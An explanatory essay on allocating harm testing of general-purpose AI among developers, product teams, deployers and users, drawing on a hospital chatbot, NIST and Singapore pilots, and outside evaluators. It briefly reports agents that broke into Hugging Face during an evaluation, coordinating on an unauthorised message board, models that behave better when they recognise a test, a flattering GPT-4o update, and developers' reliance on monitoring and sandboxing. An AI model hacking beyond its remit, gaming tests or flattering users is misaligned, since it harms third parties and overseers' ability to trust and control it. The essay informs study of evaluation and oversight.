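# Who should test general-purpose AI for harm: developers, product teams or users

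## From model to product to user: what can be tested, and by whom

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing code and producing images, whereas most earlier AI systems did one fixed job. A small number of companies develop it. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international panel of experts. Many other organisations turn these systems into products, which very large numbers of people use. Testing general-purpose AI for harm means looking for ways it could hurt someone, preferably before anyone is hurt. Developers, product teams and users could all do some of this work, but they would be testing different things.

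The main distinction is between a model, which is the trained network, and a product, which is what people use and combines a model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

### From the training run to the patient

Hospital chatbots show how a model reaches a user. In April 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut hospital network with more than 500 locations (HealthTech, 2026), launched PatientGPT, a chatbot for its patients. The journalist Katie Palmer (2026) described how it works in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*. A patient who takes the weight-loss drug Mounjaro might ask such a chatbot about gut pain.

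A developer is the company that trains the model. It gathers an enormous amount of text and images, trains the model for weeks or months, then alternates between further training and tests until the model meets its specification. The developer can see the training data, its own test results and versions that nobody outside has used, and it can retrain the model. But it usually cannot see the people who use a product built on the model. Vanderbilt Health in Tennessee, for example, runs an assistant in its patient portal on a language model from OpenAI, and says that OpenAI retains none of the patient information. If a patient gets a badly chosen question from the assistant, OpenAI has no transcript to examine unless the hospital supplies one.

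The product team comes next, and builds or configures a product on a model. PatientGPT's product team is K Health, a clinical AI company. The chatbot has a large medical knowledge base and access to the patient's record, so it can take the Mounjaro prescription into account when replying about gut pain. When patients describe their own symptoms, the chatbot switches to a brusquer intake interview that also draws on fixed clinical flowcharts, and ends by naming a next step. If that step is urgent or emergency care, it refuses further questions. According to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026), PatientGPT does not diagnose or prescribe, and separate review programs check each answer against clinical guidelines before the patient sees it. A test of the model alone covers none of these parts, but K Health can change all of them and observe how they work together.

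Hartford is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product under its authority. It provides the patients, their records and the clinics the chatbot sends them to. It decides who gets access and how many conversations its clinicians read. Hartford's chief executive, Jeffrey Flaks, has said that keeping the chatbot inside its own systems lets Hartford oversee quality, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026).

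The patient describes a particular pain in their own words, leaving out whatever they forget to mention, and neither the developer nor the product team had that description to test with. In Hartford's early testing, about a third of the conversations turned to the patient's own symptoms. The patient sees only one conversation and can change only the wording of the question, but decides whether to go to the emergency room and finds out whether that decision was right. When a parent asks about a child, the child is an affected person but not a user.

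In practice, these roles overlap. Hartford owns a stake in K Health. Vanderbilt configured its assistant itself, using its own triage protocols and national nursing guidelines, so it is both product team and deployer. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is developer, product team and deployer. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026) shows that it also sells a version to health organisations, and in that case the hospital is the deployer. Saying that "OpenAI should test" could therefore mean that it should test the model, test the product, or monitor what happens to the people who use it.

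### Kinds of test

| Kind of test | What the testers do | When they can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions to a model or product and score the answers by a rule | Before release |
| Red teaming | Try deliberately to make the system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the fault | Before release, and again afterwards |
| Product-level test | Try the whole product, as configured, on cases from its intended use | Before launch, once a team has built the product |
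| Field test | Have people use the product for ordinary tasks and record the results | Before launch with a small group, or afterwards |
| User report | Flag a bad answer or an injury | Once real people use the product, in a pilot or after launch |
| Monitoring after release | Sample live conversations, count failures, trace incidents | After release only |

"Before release" can refer to either of two releases. The developer releases a model, and some time later a hospital launches a product that contains it. Vanderbilt could test its assistant before any patient used it, but only after OpenAI had made the model available. If such a test exposes a fault in the model, the developer learns of it too late for its own pre-release checks. The developer could not have run the same test earlier, because the assistant did not yet exist.

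A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) shows how much three of these methods differ on a single task. It tested several applications, including a meal planner. In what NIST called model testing, the planner received set prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that took account of a nut allergy. Red teamers were instructed to make the planner produce recipes with allergens or other forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own restrictions or preferences, then answered a questionnaire on, among other things, how likely they were to cook it. Testing with set prompts cannot measure that likelihood. NIST's "model testing" was done on finished applications, whereas the term usually means testing the model alone.

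PatientGPT went through several of these tests, and the results are harder to interpret than they look. An initial red-teaming study found that the chatbot failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, sometimes by treating urgent symptoms as less urgent. The study did not specify the scenarios. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told Palmer that the rate was not abnormal for red teaming, where a very low figure suggests that the testers have not tried hard enough. But he said nobody could judge what the rate meant without knowing the scenarios. A later pilot of 400 real conversations showed no apparent safety issues. K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, thought the chatbot had passed.

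A pilot of 400 conversations can miss a rare failure. If each conversation has the same independent chance *p* of a serious failure, and reviewers notice every one, the chance of seeing none in 400 is (1 − *p*)^400, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. A pilot with no observed failures is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a serious failure in roughly one conversation in 130. Hartford was about to offer the chatbot to tens of thousands of patients. The hospital also analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety before the full rollout, Christopher Cheney reported in HealthLeaders, but a sample of that size has the same weakness.

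After launch, the number of conversations grows and people review a smaller share of them. In Hartford's pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation. For the launch, Hartford planned to have clinicians read a random 20 or so a day, while a separate AI agent (an LLM judge) reviewed all of them. On a day with 1,000 conversations, people would read 2%. User reports might fill part of the gap, but they tend to decline over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant for clinicians at a European university hospital. The pilot had 28 physicians. Over the following five months, 1,028 people used the assistant in 14,910 conversations, yet the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. Those users were professionals with a stake in the tool, so patients may well report even less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*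 (2026) describes monitoring after release across the industry as still "largely voluntary, fragmented, and weakly standardised".

Researchers have put more effort into measuring models than into measuring how users interact with them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 academic articles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between output and user (some measures fall into more than one category). Even the last share slightly overstates how much the field tests for harm to users, since 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern trust, and a patient can trust a chatbot that gives bad advice. The search for articles ended in early 2024 and covered AI of all kinds, so the proportions for today's chatbots may differ.

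### Harms that travel with the model, and harms that depend on the setting

Model-level tests can settle more about some harms than others. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for dangers that people assess without reference to a particular application, such as a model's ability to help with a bioweapon or to evade human control. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of judging a system in the setting where it will operate. The paper gives the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

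Medical advice is mostly downstream in this sense. "Rest and drink water" may be adequate advice for most people with a sore stomach but dangerous for someone with an inflamed pancreas. Whether it is safe depends on who is asking, what they left out and what they do next.

Some critics think far fewer harms can be tested upstream, in the model itself, than developers assume. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). They pointed out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model never receives the linked page or the attachment, so it could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. They made the same argument about bioweapons. Most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering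 requests. They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

This argument is stronger for refusals than for tests. Nobody can tell from a single question on cell culture whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker wrote it. But a tester can measure how much a model helps people through the difficult laboratory steps without knowing anything about a particular user, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted red teams to give early warning of new things attackers could do. They also claimed that the dangerous information was on the internet anyway, but that was in March 2024, when models were far weaker. Tests for help with weapons should therefore still be done mainly on the model itself, even if many of the defences belong elsewhere.

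The safety of medical advice depends partly on the model as well as the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded reliance on flawed medical advice from their argument and said that studying models makes sense there. A model that gets a drug interaction wrong is likely to repeat the error in every hospital that uses it. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, replying to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), concluded that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system or its place of use, and that blanket statements either way do not help. That seems right, and it means that one harm may need tests at more than one point.

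### Who can test, who must, and who answers for the harm

Arguments about testing often confuse the ability to test with the duty to test and with liability for harm. Ability depends on access and skill. Only a developer, or someone it gives access to, can test a model before release. Hartford can read its patients' conversations, but the developer of a model inside a hospital product often cannot. Patients have evidence of their own, such as whether their pain went away.

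A party's ability to test does not settle whether it should have a duty to test. Patients can report bad answers, but few people would penalise a sick person for failing to. A duty can also fall on a party that cannot fulfil it. A hospital ordered to examine a model's training data could not do so unless the developer gave it access. Developers also have little incentive to look for hacking uses they cannot prevent, since finding them would only cause embarrassment. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would have outside evaluators lead this kind of red teaming.

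Liability concerns who pays or faces punishment after something goes wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law usually limits liability to harms that a party could foresee. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, but the paper does not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since they keep control over the systems they release. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, told Palmer that the risks are much higher for a health system that puts its brand on a chatbot than for a general chatbot that happens to answer health questions.

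Suppose PatientGPT tells someone with an emergency to wait, in a conversation that no clinician reads. K Health might have caught the fault with better test cases. Hartford might have caught it with a larger daily sample, or with an easy way for patients to complain; Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati asked whether any such channel existed. A developer might have caught a weakness in the underlying model. Each could have tested for something relevant, but that doesn't mean each had a duty to, or that a court would make each of them pay damages. Legislators can assign duties by role, as the EU's AI Act does for "providers" and "deployers", but the roles become harder to distinguish once a hospital modifies a model.

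People who want developers to do most of the testing point to developers' privileged knowledge and control over early decisions. Those who favor product teams and deployers reply that a system's effects on people depend on context; *The factory gate fallacy* (2026) takes its name from the belief that safety work ends where the product is made. Those who favor users argue that users bring problems no tester thought of and live with the results. Others distrust any party testing its own work. Researchers at Mount Sinai ran the first independent safety evaluation of OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health when it was already on the market. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School then said that such evaluation should be routine, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

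The most common view is that the work should be shared. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration came to this view after a public consultation. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) says that developers and deployers should both be accountable, that developers should tell deployers what uses they intend, and that deployers should report back on refinements and actual effects. It leaves the exact allocation of responsibility for others to work out.

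## The case for testing by developers

One argument for having developers do most of the testing is that they have access to unfinished versions of the model, its internal activity and records of how people use it. Some dangerous faults show up only in these sources.

### What only the developer can examine

Developers usually train a model to be capable first and to refuse dangerous requests afterwards. They then add filters that block harmful questions and answers. If someone tests the finished product by asking for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal, the model may be unable to help, or the refusal training or filters may have prevented it from helping. The developer can find out which by testing a version without those safeguards.

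This matters because safeguards fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers (filters that sort harmful requests from harmless ones) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). While a filter has a gap, the danger depends on what the model can do without it, and someone testing the product may learn nothing about that. If a filter lets through one attempt in 1,000, a tester who makes 200 attempts has an 82% chance (0.999^200) of seeing none get through, whether the model behind it is harmless or very dangerous. An attacker with a script can make many more attempts, and so is more likely to get one through.

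Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a problem called evaluation awareness. A model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave more safely during the test, which would make good behaviour in testing weak evidence of good behaviour later. Anyone with access to the internal activity can look for signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress them, and rerun the test to see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have this "white-box" access too, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets it.

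Developers can experiment with training itself. They can compare versions of a model from before and after a fault appeared to see which stage of training caused it. They can also deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault and check whether their tests catch it. Once they understand a fault, they can retrain the model, whereas a hospital using the model can only add instructions and filters or switch to another one.

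After release, the developer has records from many kinds of user. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, finds patterns in those records without having staff read private chats. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters. The language model then writes a title and description for each cluster, and the system drops clusters that come from too few people or could still identify someone. Analysts see the remaining clusters, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a trial on synthetic conversations with a known mix of topics, Clio recovered the mix with 94% accuracy.

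Clio can reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each request looked ordinary, and only the repetition across accounts revealed the scheme. A product team that served one of those accounts would have had little reason to suspect it.

But a developer can analyse only the conversations it holds, which excludes those with Vanderbilt's assistant. The records also do not show what people did after they closed the chat.

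### One fix, many products

A fault in the model can appear in every product built on it. Suppose 50 hospitals build on a model that misstates a drug interaction, and each hospital has a 90% chance of catching the error. The chance that all 50 catch it is about 0.5%, and on average five launch with the fault. A developer with the same 90% chance of catching the error would usually keep it out of all 50 hospitals, with one round of tests instead of 50.

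The average is still five hospitals, because the developer misses the error one time in ten, and then all 50 hospitals get it. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the fault spread through ChatGPT within days. If the developer and the hospitals both test, and their misses are independent, the average falls to half a hospital. In practice the misses would overlap, since hospitals may borrow the developer's test questions. This arithmetic is a much better argument for developers testing first than for only developers testing.

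A fix may also take time to reach users. A hospital that has tied its product to an older version of a model keeps the fault until it switches, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes a modest version of the developers' case. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong with the model, and that working out which ones takes skill and careful thought. The word "sometimes" makes this position easy to defend, since one good case for changing the model is enough to refute the claim that safety measures never belong there. The argument shows that developers have safety work to do, but gives little indication of how much.

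One way to decide who should test for a harm is to ask what a tester needs to know to recognise it. A tester can recognise a false claim about a drug interaction without knowing who asked, but may need to know about the patient to recognise bad advice about stomach pain. The objection that models lack context is also mainly about people who misuse a model that does as they ask, so it is weaker when the model does something dangerous that nobody asked for.

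### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

Product-level testing and user reports could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during the developer's own testing, with no customer involved. It was not the only such case. Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations during testing, according to disclosures that Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) described as a reason for public testing tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't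 keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators therefore want outside tests during training, well before release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly treats a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) as less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company. There the model may write code, run experiments and have access to valuable systems.

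This is probably the best argument for a duty on developers, since nobody else can carry it out. It also exposes a weakness, because when only the developer can test, the public also depends on the developer to learn that something went wrong. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Holz credited the companies with disclosing the incidents but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

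### What a developer tests before a release

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of leading developers, describes two stages of testing. Internal teams first measure whether a model has a dangerous capability. If the model crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The forum acknowledges that this decision depends partly on where the model will run.

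Measuring a capability takes more than a list of questions. OpenAI also has subject experts work with a model directly and record their judgements in surveys. It distinguishes this from red teaming, in which people attack particular safeguards. A virologist might find that a model gives correct facts but poor practical advice, which a multiple-choice benchmark could miss.

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's risk report covers several models, including unreleased ones, and sets out the argument that the tests are meant to support. The 186-page report assesses four threats, including misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

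Hardly any of the evidence in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is available to a hospital. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal from testers. It then argues that the faults it knows about would cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It bases this last claim on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Finally, it argues that monitoring, restricted computing environments and code review would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

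The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow. Unusually, the report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the blogger's summary, it is also less confident than before in its rating for automated research, because models could solve nearly every task in the best tests, which could therefore no longer show how much further their abilities went.

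Outside testers have the same problem. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

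### What developers report about everyday harms

A company can test thoroughly for catastrophe and say little about more ordinary harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models to 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It checked both groups for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

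Annotators scored reports from 0 to 3 for the detail they gave on each of seven subjects. A report that didn't mention the subject got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. Concrete results with little explanation of the method got 2, and a 3 required enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. In a statistical model, developers' odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower than third parties', depending on the subject.

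The 0.77 seems to include some of developers' later publications. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for release reports alone. Averages also varied by company, from 1.30 for Google and 1.18 for Meta to 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic.

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined. Meta, for instance, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its most recent one. The average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year show that the two trends are not equally clear:

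| Third quarter of | Models released | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Environmental reporting fell and stayed low. Bias reporting fell until 2024, was still only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, and then recovered. The recovery may not last, because the last quarter had only 11 models and the mix of companies differs from quarter to quarter.

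The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers to find out why the gaps existed. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said the company considered bias but played it down in the current political climate. Another said companies left out environmental figures because they did not want to look bad. Sensitive content got more attention, partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech damages a company's reputation. Some interviewees gave more practical reasons, such as having too few staff and lacking good ways to measure some of these harms.

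These interviews are better evidence of motives than the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is of testing quality. The study scored what organisations reported, as its authors acknowledge, and did not judge whether the tests were sound. A company may run a good bias test and publish nothing, or describe a poor one in full.

The design of the comparison also favours third parties. A third-party source enters the sample because it contains an evaluation, while a developer scores zero on every subject it doesn't report. A developer that reports two of the seven subjects in perfect detail and omits the rest would average 6/7, or 0.86. An academic paper that covers only bias, in the same detail, would score 3, with no penalty for omitting the other six subjects. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers among the third-party studies they found by searching, and peer reviewers expect authors to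 explain their methods. Given what the interviewees said, some gap would probably remain after correcting for all this, but its size is unknown.

The sample also excludes biosecurity, where developers publish some of their most detailed work. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and Apollo because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the chemical and biological tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind item by item against a reporting standard, which was possible because the companies had documented the tests in some depth.

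On some subjects, third parties cannot supply the information that developers leave out. Only 8% of the developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and there was almost no outside work on the subject. A researcher can test a public model for bias, but cannot work out from its answers how many people labelled its data or what they earned. In such cases, requiring developers to disclose information may achieve more than requiring them to test their models.

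### Outside evaluators and their independence

A company that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product or admit something embarrassing, so it has a reason not to look very hard. The usual proposal is to bring in outside evaluators, and developers accept this in principle. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, presents such tests as additional evidence for a developer's claims about capabilities and safeguards.

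How much an outsider can add depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Resources are also a problem. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

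METR's work during 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. For the Hugging Face investigation, three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of the report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent. But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat, so readers would have had to rely on OpenAI to know whether it could happen again.

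*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is based only on the company's internal report. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Even this limited access changed their assessment, because examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

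Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. An earlier review by METR (2026) was also critical, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. These reviews are evidence against the suspicion that METR simply approves what it sees, though they don't show how Anthropic would have used its veto against a more damaging finding.

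Access has since widened. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that, from October, six METR staff could use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

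Wider access did not make the evidence public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since spreading the information could increase the danger. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot settle that disagreement from what was published.

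Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also housed some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

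METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if its staff never soften their findings. Social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand these systems well enough to assess them and many of those people have worked together.

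Fully independent tests would not be conclusive either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implied more than a very young science could deliver. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to disprove. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise considers independent evaluations valuable but the science too immature to certify a system as safe. METR has had to develop many of its methods while using them, without the kind of established rules that a bank's auditor can apply.

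Better technology could ease the conflict over secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, pointed out that the developer needs to protect its model and the evaluator needs to protect its test questions, which lose their value if the developer can train on them. Google DeepMind has since tried using cryptographically secure environments, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, presented as a way to build trust in benchmark results. This approach suits fixed sets of questions but would help much less with an incident, where investigators have to read internal records and question staff.

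Even a good outside test protects people only if the company acts on the results. In November 2026 the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) they found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record.

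That figure is an upper limit on inaction, because a company counted as having acted only if it publicly documented a change and credited the finding that prompted it. A developer that quietly fixed a fault would appear to have done nothing, and outsiders would have to test again to find out. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in fields such as medicine, transport and finance. Some bills in the US Congress would involve government evaluators, but until a law requires access, a developer can refuse to let testers back in.

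## The case for testing by product teams, and how they do it

The main argument for testing by product teams is that they know what their product is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not. They can also usually test it without special access, because they already have its instructions, data sources and filters.

### Why the use matters

In their 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that questions about a model's safety are meaningless unless they specify a context. Besides phishing, they used the example of disinformation. Even if a model refuses every request to write something false, a propagandist can have it summarise true news stories and then add a misleading frame. They cited research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. They thought people kept treating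 safety as a property of models because it was convenient. Under that view, a company could establish that its model was safe before release, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed.

This is an incomplete argument for testing products. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences against misuse to be further downstream than any AI product, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They expected their argument to apply less strongly to bias, accidents and malicious instructions hidden in a document. O'Keefe's point that some safety measures belong with the model also still holds. A product team can help prevent misuse by giving its product a narrow purpose. For example, a hospital's chatbot can decline to write emails, and its patients lose very little.

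Wang and colleagues give a better argument about unintended failures. An older AI system, such as one that predicts loan defaults, has a fixed task. Its developers hold back some data during training and later check the system's predictions against the known outcomes. The test has an obvious target and a limited range of cases to cover, and a second evaluator can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may reveal little about how it will do a particular job. The paper uses the term "framing trap" for the mistake of leaving out the people and institutions around a system. Wang and colleagues think evaluators can hardly avoid this mistake when they test a general-purpose model by itself.

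A product team regains much of this. Once a hospital decides that a model will summarise medical reports, there are right answers again, and a doctor can write them down. Results are still harder to reproduce than they were for the loan system, because the same product may give different answers to the same question.

### The comparison with banks, aircraft and drugs

*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, the 2026 essay on the factory gate fallacy, draws on nine older industries. In banking, 2011 guidance from US regulators made each bank responsible for the models it used, including those it bought. At each bank, one group builds or owns a model, a separate group validates it, and internal auditors check the process. In aviation, Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, but airlines and maintenance companies must have their own safety staff. In medicine, hospitals and distributors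 report side effects, because these appear in patients and drug combinations that the trials did not include.

The author explains the pattern with two ideas from safety research. Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures to control how the parts of a system interact, and many of those interactions arise only once the system is running in its real setting. Jens Rasmussen describes how organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practice without anyone deciding to, and a distant manufacturer cannot see that drift. The author, a cybersecurity practitioner, acknowledges that Claude helped extend the argument to the other eight industries. The examples are better read as illustrations than as a researched history.

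The closest comparison to a product team using general-purpose AI is a bank that buys a credit model. The bank knows its own borrowers and how heavily its staff rely on the score, and the vendor does not. A hospital that licenses a language model is in much the same position.

The comparisons with aircraft and drugs are weaker, since both industries also test heavily before a product reaches an operator. Regulators require drug trials even though hospitals will report side effects later. If AI followed these industries, product teams would test in addition to developers, which the essay does not really dispute. It concedes that the developer's own controls must be the binding ones for pandemics, mass-casualty cyberattacks and similar dangers, because no hospital or bank could undo the harm.

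A drug company runs its trials for a stated condition. A general-purpose model has none, so the first trial for its intended use can take place only when someone builds a product. The product team's role is therefore closer to the drug company's than to the hospital ward's. It also differs from an airline's, because an airline does not redesign the wings, whereas a product team rewrites the model's instructions, connects it to new data and sometimes retrains it. Wang and colleagues point out that after such changes nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original components. These differences make the case for product-level testing stronger than the essay makes it, and the testing more demanding.

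Product teams also differ from airlines in ways that make testing harder to do well. An aircraft stays the same until a mechanic works on it and signs the log, but a supplier can change a hosted model overnight under the same name. Airlines are few and licensed, and manufacturers send them manuals and repair notices, whereas almost anyone can build a product on a language model in an afternoon.

### What teams did in Singapore

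The most detailed public account of product-level testing comes from a pilot in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025 and published *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems* later that year. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were live, including seven in beta or with limited groups of users. Only five served people outside the organisation, and in 12 a person checked or acted on the output.

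The organisers did not ask to see the test results. The pilot therefore shows what teams worried about and how they tested, but not how many failures they found or whether a developer's tests would have missed any of them.

Product teams first list the harms that matter for their particular use. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, named for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use came next, with nine each. The details varied more than these categories suggest. CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious messages on WhatsApp, worried that attackers would trick it into labelling a scam as genuine. A company that builds chatbots for Malaysian utilities and public agencies worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. A model developer could have imagined either problem but would have had no particular reason to test for it.

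IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) has since set out a routine for this step. The team lists the common ways people will use the product, identifies the risks that apply to each, and keeps the risks that could cause serious harm or legal trouble. For a medical chatbot that doctors use, one such risk is that it recommends a lower level of care for some groups of patients, who would be harmed without ever using the product themselves.

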